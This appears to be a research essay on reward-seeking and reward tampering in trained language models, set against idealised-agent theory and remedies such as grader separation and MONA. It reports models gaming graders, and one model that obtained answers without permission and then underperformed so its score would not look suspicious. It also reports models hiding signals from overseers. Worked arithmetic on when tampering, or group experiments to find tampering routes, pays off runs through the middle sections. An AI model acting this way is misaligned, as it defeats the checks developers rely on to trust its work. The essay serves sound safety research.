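A model can know that its code will be graded and still write what the user asked for, rather than try to please the grader. According to the Fable 5 card, the model's awareness was mostly a passive belief that it would be graded, though in some cases the model seemed to be deliberately satisfying the grader. Suppressing the representation of this awareness mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

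Suppression also measures something different from the grader gap, namely how a model's behavior changes when it thinks less about being graded. A reward-seeker should reverse its behavior when it believes its grader wants the opposite, and Højmark and colleagues tested for that.

One incident in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview looks much more like reward-seeking. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was thinking about how an observer would judge its score, but we can't tell from a single transcript how often this happens or why the model wanted the score.

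### Approval, quality and reward

A model can care what a grader prefers without wanting reward. Højmark and colleagues also count monitors that check a model after release as graders, and a model might care only about a grader's verdict, not about the stored score that an ideal reward-maximizer would overwrite. The experiment can't distinguish these two aims because the documents changed the model's beliefs about how to earn a good verdict, but not about what happens to the verdict afterwards.

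A model might also treat the grader as an expert. In one published sample document, a script for a video about code review, an engineer explains that graders see comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python and that code that uses them passes 96% of quality checks. A model whose only aim was to write good code could reasonably follow that advice over users' preferences. This explains broken promises much less well. It also doesn't explain why the late version relied on the grader more than the early one, unless training had taught it that graders are a good guide to quality.

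The grader gap also cannot show whether a model wants reward as an end or as a means, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. Some people who first looked at o3's reasoning concluded that the model only wanted reward on the episode and was therefore less worrying, but a researcher who worked on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed.

The researcher argued that going straight for reward works so well in capabilities training that a model with a long-term goal might come to do it automatically, without thinking about the goal. Its reasoning would then look like that of a model with no such goal. The researcher doubted that this version of o3 was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. That makes the simpler interpretation more likely for o3, but this reason will weaken as models improve.

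The same discussion left open whether safety training had removed the tendency or hidden it. The researcher was confident that the released o3 often held back because it recognised a test, since this explanation appeared at length in its reasoning. An earlier OpenAI post, quoted in a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, reported that reasoning about the reward process increased again when safety training was followed by more capabilities training. OpenAI had not studied this in depth.

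Højmark and colleagues did not apply their document method to the released o3, so their best measurement doesn't settle whether released models act on what they believe is rewarded. But the 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that a released model can favour what its grader rewards. The researchers also warn that safety training might only teach a reward-seeking model that graders reward good behaviour in certain settings. The promise experiment shows how that could look, because the late version became honest as soon as it believed honesty was rewarded.

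These experiments bear on Turner's first prediction but don't refute it. The late o3 developed its tendency through fairly standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximize reward, which comes close to meeting his condition on how the tendency must arise. But he also asks for a model that gives up completing a task to get more reward. In the style tests, the model could complete the task in any style it chose, and in the promise test, the grader rewarded completing the task. The toy environment comes closer, since following the hint means disobeying the instruction, but it is a single artificial task, and Turner requires a rate above 70% across diverse tasks.

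His condition on method is further from being met. A model that uses single quotes to please its grader, or breaks a promise to make the tests pass, is earning its reward without changing a stored score or deceiving the program that assigns it. Højmark and colleagues found that both versions of o3, when given command-line access in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, searched for grading scripts and similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. Reading a grading script would help a model tamper with it, but would also help it write code that passes.

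Turner's second prediction was that nobody would show such behaviour arising independently of the text about AI in models' training data. The early and late versions of o3 had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why the late version gave more weight to its grader. Reinforcement learning must have contributed, but it may have done so by strengthening a stereotype of reward-seeking AI that both versions had already learned in pretraining.

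## Which assumptions and remedies of the theory need changing

By the end of its capabilities training, o3 gave its grader's preferences more weight than it had earlier. The agents in the theory of idealized agents also care about what is rewarded, but the theory's arguments rely on further assumptions about what the agent perceives, how it plans and how long it keeps learning. If a trained model breaks one of these assumptions, the conclusions and remedies that depend on it may fail.

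| What the theory supposes | What outcome-based training does now | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent observes its reward | The training system gets the score after the model has finished | Agents that store their results and reread them |
| It plans with explicit hypotheses about the world | One network produces the actions and holds no separate list of hypotheses | Models that write out theories about their graders and test them |
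| It cares about a long or unlimited future | Each action gets credit for the result of one episode | Longer episodes, and learning that continues after release |
| Reward is its only evidence of what people want | The model also learns from human writing and reads instructions | Far more training on outcomes relative to everything else |
| It tests tampering itself and remembers the result | The search runs across many episodes, and the weights keep what worked | Memory that lasts from one attempt to the next |
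| It acts alone | Copies mostly work separately, though some now work in groups | Groups that share one reward and so act like a single agent |

### Reward as something the agent observes

AIXI receives a reward with every observation and learns what to do from the record of those rewards. *Self-Credit* (2026), which proposes a training method for language-model agents, describes a more typical arrangement. At each turn, the agent's state contains the request and the history of its thoughts, actions and observations. The training algorithm receives a score of 0 or 1 for the whole attempt, but the agent's state does not include that score. Even an agent that saw the score could do little with it during the attempt, because agentic tasks typically give only a success or failure signal at the end of the episode (*TAPO*, 2026).

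Cohen's 2022 argument begins with an agent that has a long record of rewards and two theories that fit that record equally well. A language model trained in the usual way has no such record, so it has to infer what its grader rewards from the task, any tests it can run, and what it has read. Consistent with this, Højmark and colleagues found that documents alone could change o3's behaviour towards its grader.

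The gap between trained agents and idealized ones narrows when an agent keeps a record of its results. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights saved verdicts on their past attempts, along with later corrections, in an external memory. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed collection of documents. The memory also led to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Such an agent receives verdicts as observations, as AIXI does, and can form theories about what produces good ones, but the memory doesn't give it a reason to seek them.

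### AIXI without reward

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) addresses the same assumption by defining a version of AIXI that doesn't need reward. This agent assigns a utility to each possible history of actions and observations and follows the policy with the highest expected utility. A sum of rewards is then one utility function among many.

The main condition is that utility must be continuous, which roughly means that events matter less and less the further off they are. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In one example, the agent gets a single reward, which is 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t. It should act at some point, but it would always do better to wait one more step.

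Wyeth and Hutter argue that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it, so they want a theory in which people can specify the goal. Their extension also makes AIXI a possible model for systems that aim at something other than reward, as Turner thinks language models do. But it doesn't remove the tampering problem. Utility still depends on what the agent observes, and Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box although it had no reward to maximize. Designers could give a low utility to histories in which the agent fakes its observations, but they would first have to describe those histories.

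The extension also reveals a choice about shutdown. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain point, which could mean that the agent might die there, or only that the hypothesis doesn't specify what comes next. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. Wyeth and Hutter give step t a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so always taking the safe action is worth 1.

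If the end of the predictions means death, always taking the risk is worth

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

and the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, a cautious agent might assume the lowest reward possible from then on. The lowest reward here is 1, which makes the risky policy worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. The earlier result that the threat of shutdown can deter an agent from testing therefore assumes an agent that expects no reward afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as "exploratory and not very deep", and they don't claim to know which reading is right.

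### Planning by predicting oneself

AIXI chooses an action by searching through everything it might do later. A language model mostly relies on what training has stored in its weights, which seems to put it outside the theory. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that comes between the two. They call it Self-AIXI, and its rule is

action = argmax_a Σ_π ω(π | h) Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a).

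Here h is the history so far. Each ν is a hypothesis about the world, with current weight w, and each π is a hypothesis about the agent's own policy, with weight ω. Q is the discounted reward the agent would collect in world ν if it took action a now and followed policy π afterwards.

AIXI plans as if it will act perfectly at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own later behavior and chooses the best current action given that prediction. That action becomes new evidence about how it behaves, so its prediction of itself improves, and small improvements build on one another. An approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three of five small test environments and matched it in the other two.

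Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time, provided that a certain condition holds. An example with invented numbers shows why the proof needs a condition. An agent has ten steps left, and honest work earns 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. It could instead spend one step setting up a way to tamper, which earns nothing, and then collect 1 on each of the other nine steps. AIXI compares 9 with 6 and sets it up. Self-AIXI has to predict whether it would follow through. If it gives this a probability q, and otherwise expects to return to honest work, setting up is worth

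9q + 5.4(1 − q) = 5.4 + 3.6q.

This is more than 6 only when q is above 1/6. An agent that has never tampered may put q lower, so it never sets anything up and never learns that it would have followed through. The condition rules out agents that stay stuck in this way by requiring the agent's play to be nearly as close to optimal after actions it avoids as after those it takes. Catt and colleagues only conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition, except in some exotic cases.

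Self-AIXI weakens the objection that an agent acting from habit can't behave like an ideal planner. Such an agent can come to behave like one by improving its habits, without searching far ahead. But Self-AIXI still holds exact probabilities over hypotheses about the world and estimates the future reward of each action. A language model trained with GRPO does neither explicitly. It can write down a theory about its grader and act on it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, but nothing guarantees that it weighs such theories consistently or acts on the best one.

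### How far ahead training looks

Discussions of long-running agents often confuse different kinds of length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between episode length, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given level of reliability. A longer time horizon means that a model can do longer tasks, but it isn't evidence that the model cares about reward further in the future.

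Training can reinforce an early action for a much later benefit only if both fall within one episode. Developers have been lengthening episodes. *KLong* (2026), for example, trains agents on tasks that involve long-running experiments and would overflow the model's context window without some way of managing the text. Training on episodes this long can reinforce tampering that needs more preparation.

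Continual learning could remove the boundary between episodes. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that deployed agents should keep learning wherever a measure of success is still available, such as how often programmers accept a coding assistant's suggestions. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a system that updates a model's weights from single attempts made during deployment. It is a research proposal, so it doesn't show that large developers already train their released models this way.

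An agent can also learn after release without any change to its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes this kind of update as

U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′),

where θ is the model's weights, s is the information stored around the model, and e is its new experience. Only s changes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares updates to the weights with updates to what the model reads. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning on verifiable results can improve how agents use the experience they have kept.

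That combination could bring agents closer to the theory than memory alone does. Suppose an agent writes a note during one task that helps it tamper in the next. If developers score each task separately, the note gets no credit for the later gain, but if they score a series of tasks together, training can reinforce writing such notes, and the agent learns to act for reward beyond its present task. The convergence claim of AIXI Labs has two conditions, long horizons and continual learning, and present systems are moving faster towards the first. The effect of continual learning depends heavily on where developers end an episode.

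### Other evidence of what people want

AIXI treats an instruction as one more observation, useful only if it helps to predict reward. A language model starts from a huge amount of human writing and reads its task in words, so it has much better evidence of what people want than a score provides. But the weight update depends only on the score, even when the model earned a high score by ignoring the instruction.

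Some theorists had already tried giving their agents other evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe a "direct learning" agent, which treats the intended reward function as unknown and learns about it from data the user provides, such as verbal instructions or demonstrations. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent goes to the user as soon as it can, learns that it should collect diamonds, and does so. Under assumptions similar to those for their other designs, it has no incentive to distort the user's data. However, it may seek more data than the user wants to give, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it could forcibly interrogate the user.

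The designers of such an agent must also specify how the user's data relate to what the user wants. One possible assumption, that users act more or less rationally, fails for data the agent has corrupted. A second design avoids this problem. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximizes that function. The agent's actual behavior can't change which function this is, because the choice depends only on what would have happened under the fixed policy.

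Unlike these designs, language models have a good idea of what a request means before they receive any reward. The theory should treat this understanding as evidence and account for how much weight the model still gives it after reinforcement learning. The broken promises of late o3 suggest that this weight can fall considerably.

### Who runs the test

Cohen's agent chooses its own test, gives up reward to run it, and uses what it learns for the rest of its life. Outcome-based training instead spreads the search across a very large number of attempts, and during each one the model has no memory of the others. This search doesn't require the model to judge, in any attempt, that a test is worthwhile.

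This makes some tampering easier than the theory implies. According to the earlier horizon calculation, an agent shouldn't test whether it can tamper when too few steps remain to benefit. That limit disappears in training, because a failed attempt loses little reward and later episodes benefit from a successful one. Other tampering becomes harder, because the weight update can't arrive at an untried test by reasoning, as Cohen's agent can.

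The two kinds of search also differ in how general their results are. Cohen's agent learns that its reward depends on the camera's reading, and it could apply this to any new way of changing the reading. A weight update might give a model only a tendency to edit test files. The version of gpt-oss that Redwood Research trained to cheat seems to have learned something more general than that, so the difference is one of degree.

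Memory between attempts would bring agents closer to Cohen's. *Continual Learning Exam* includes a setting where an agent gets diagnostic feedback after a failed submission and can revise its work. An agent with two submissions can use one to find out how the grader responds. If it also kept notes from task to task, it could record that a forged result had passed and forge one again without any change to its weights. Developers can at least read and delete such notes, which is much harder with a habit stored in the weights.

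### Agents that don't act alone

The theory describes a single agent, so it doesn't describe the cooperation in the Hugging Face incident well. The agents there pooled their discoveries, and some gave up their own runs for the group's experiments. AIXI treats everyone else as part of its environment, and Cohen considered other advanced agents only as guards whom the most capable agent could bribe.

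Groups change the arithmetic of testing. Suppose ten copies of a model each have a 10% chance of passing a task honestly, so the group expects one pass. One copy could run an experiment that ruins its own attempt but has a 50% chance of showing the other nine how to tamper and pass. The group then expects

0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 4.95 passes.

A copy that cares only about its own reward should still refuse to run the experiment. If all ten copies share the group's total reward, it should volunteer, and the experiment would be worth running with any chance of success above about 1.2%. The threat of shutdown restrains a single agent because one failed experiment can end all its future reward, whereas a group loses only one member.

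GRPO alone does not reward this kind of help, because another copy's success raises the group's average and so slightly reduces the credit a copy gets for its own success. To reward it, developers would have to score a group of copies together, and it is unclear from METR's account of the Hugging Face incident whether OpenAI had done so.

### Keeping the reward function out of reach

Current-RF optimization, one of the theory's remedies, has an agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. This requires an agent that simulates possible futures and scores them with a function that designers can set. A trained language model has no such function. The reward function is part of the training system, and any goals the model has are mixed with its knowledge of the world in one set of weights.

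The learning algorithm might partly determine whether an agent resists correction. Everitt and colleagues mention analyses of two older methods, Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will choose the best actions afterwards. It may naturally ignore later changes to its reward function, which would leave the agent no reason to resist correction. SARSA values an action by what the agent will actually do next, and some versions may naturally take such changes into account and lead the agent to try to prevent them. Outcome-based training also learns from what the model actually does, so it resembles SARSA more than Q-learning. The analogy is loose, but it gives no reason to expect that models trained this way will be indifferent to correction by default.

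The idea of a reward function that the agent's actions can't change still applies. Developers can copy the finished code out of the model's workspace and run a clean set of tests on it somewhere else. The score is then R(S; Θ) with Θ fixed, whatever the model did to its own copy of the tests. Unlike current-RF optimization, which leaves the agent able to change the reward function but removes its reason to do so, this separation prevents the change without altering the agent's motives. A model that wrongly believes it can change the reward function may therefore still try.

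Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much separation helps. They asked three models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The models couldn't see the graders' code, but they found a way to cheat on 409 of the tasks, or 22%.

The remedy they tested has two parts. A program runs a known solution, notes which files it changes, and uses this to decide which files may pass from the agent's workspace to a new sandbox that holds the grader. Then one model attacks the separated grader with its code in view, and another repairs the weakness. A repair must pass a review, accept known honest solutions, and leave the task solvable for a model that starts afresh. The cycle repeats up to a fixed limit. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks in this way, and stronger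 models then attacked the results. These are the rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5:

| State of the grader | Honest success | Successful attacks, code hidden | Successful attacks, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separation more than halved the success of a model that had to guess how the grader worked. It hardly affected a model that could read the grader's code, because that model still wrote the files that crossed into the sandbox and could design them to exploit how the grader handled them. The repairs helped more against a model that could read the code, but they also depended on separation. Without it, 92.8% of that model's attacks on repaired graders still succeeded.

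A very capable agent could presumably work out much of its grader's behaviour without seeing the code, so the right-hand column is the better guide to the agents in the theory. That column also shows how valuable information about a scorer can be, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for such information.

Zeng and colleagues also hardened 53 KernelBench tasks, which resemble the coding example with the slow function because they ask for faster code for graphics chips. Separation here included moving the timing out of the submitted program's reach. With the code hidden, Opus 5's success rate fell from 93.1% to 3.1% after separation and to zero after repairs. With the code visible, it fell from 98.1% to 92.5% after separation and to 81.1% after repairs.

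The researchers told the attackers to cheat, so these figures measure how often cheating is possible and give little evidence of how often a model would cheat unprompted. They left the effect on reinforcement learning to future work. Even a small share of exploitable tasks could matter for training. After the repairs to Terminal Bench, Opus 5 could still cheat on 17.6% of the tasks within three attempts without seeing the code. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 similar tasks would contain about 1,760 that the model could cheat on, and outcome-based training would reinforce any cheating that succeeded.

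Repairs can also reject honest work. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the checks on new repairs, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2%. Once a grader is well separated, the remaining problem is largely writing tests that check enough without rejecting good solutions.

### Approval in place of outcomes

A different remedy changes which actions the update can reinforce. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call theirs myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its whole return, including later rewards. MONA gives the action at step i credit only for

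r_i + A_i,

where r_i is the reward at that step and A_i is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only steps that looked sensible to the overseer beforehand. Cohen's boxed agent also had limits on how far ahead it looked for reward, but it needed a sealed room. MONA needs a change to the training method.

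Farquhar and colleagues prove with causal influence diagrams that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the present reward and the overseer's present approval, so it could still mislead the overseer. They also note that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model might still pursue long schemes because of a character it picked up elsewhere.

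In the first MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model received less of the measured reward but did better on good held-out tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it tried.

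In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided each case from its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, for instance by making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, the ordinary model still hid the signal, so the penalty evidently hadn't taught it to do so.

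The third experiment is the closest to the old theory. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 with every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and earn twice as much, which is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that optimized over a long horizon blocked the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. With less accurate approval, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do its task, but at some horizons it still performed well without tampering.

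The overseer must not base approval on what happens after the model acts. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The model being trained then learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Developers adopted outcome-based training largely because its results are objective and easy to obtain, and relying on an overseer's forecasts instead gives up both advantages.

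MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step, such as overwriting a test file, and much of the tampering in recent experiments was of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think developers should monitor those systems more closely instead. They developed MONA for agents whose plans people can't follow, and they accept that it would rule out some brilliant plans along with the harmful ones. MONA is best seen as a replacement for Cohen's sealed room that would become useful if long preparations for tampering became common.

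### Pessimism and its nearest substitute

Cohen's pessimistic agent has the strongest guarantee of all these designs. The version in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers the most likely world-models that together cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and plans for the worst case among them. It can also hand a decision to a human mentor, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent would.

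Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. They also prove that designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The event has to belong to a class fixed in advance, but nobody has to know which event in that class to worry about, and tampering with a grader could be one such event.

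The guarantee covers only unprecedented events. Wu and Tang's models replaced the test function from the first step of training, so any protection based on precedent would have come too late. A language model also has no ranked list of world-models from which to take the worst case. Wyeth and Hutter reach a similar worst-case rule by treating the gaps in AIXI's predictions as ignorance, but they add that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

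In practice, the nearest substitute is to keep a model close to a trusted reference. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can increase reward hacking in later training. They first trained Qwen3-14B on human preferences with a weak, medium or strong penalty for departing from the reference. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the average score from three small reward models, and compared that score with the model's real accuracy. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking was 31.1 with the weak penalty, 43.0 with the medium and 145.8 with the strong.

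This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no margins of error. The penalty also rose in both stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show that the first stage caused the difference. Their explanation is that a strong penalty makes a model's answers less varied and easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But before the second stage, the three versions differed very little on the paper's main measure of variety, and its proof shows variety rising with the penalty, the opposite of what they claim.

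The result gives developers a reason to check whether a cautious starting point makes later training safer, rather than assume that it does. It isn't evidence against the pessimistic agent, which uses a different rule. A closer test would train the model on the lowest of the three reward models' scores instead of their average, so that an answer would score well only if all three rated it highly.
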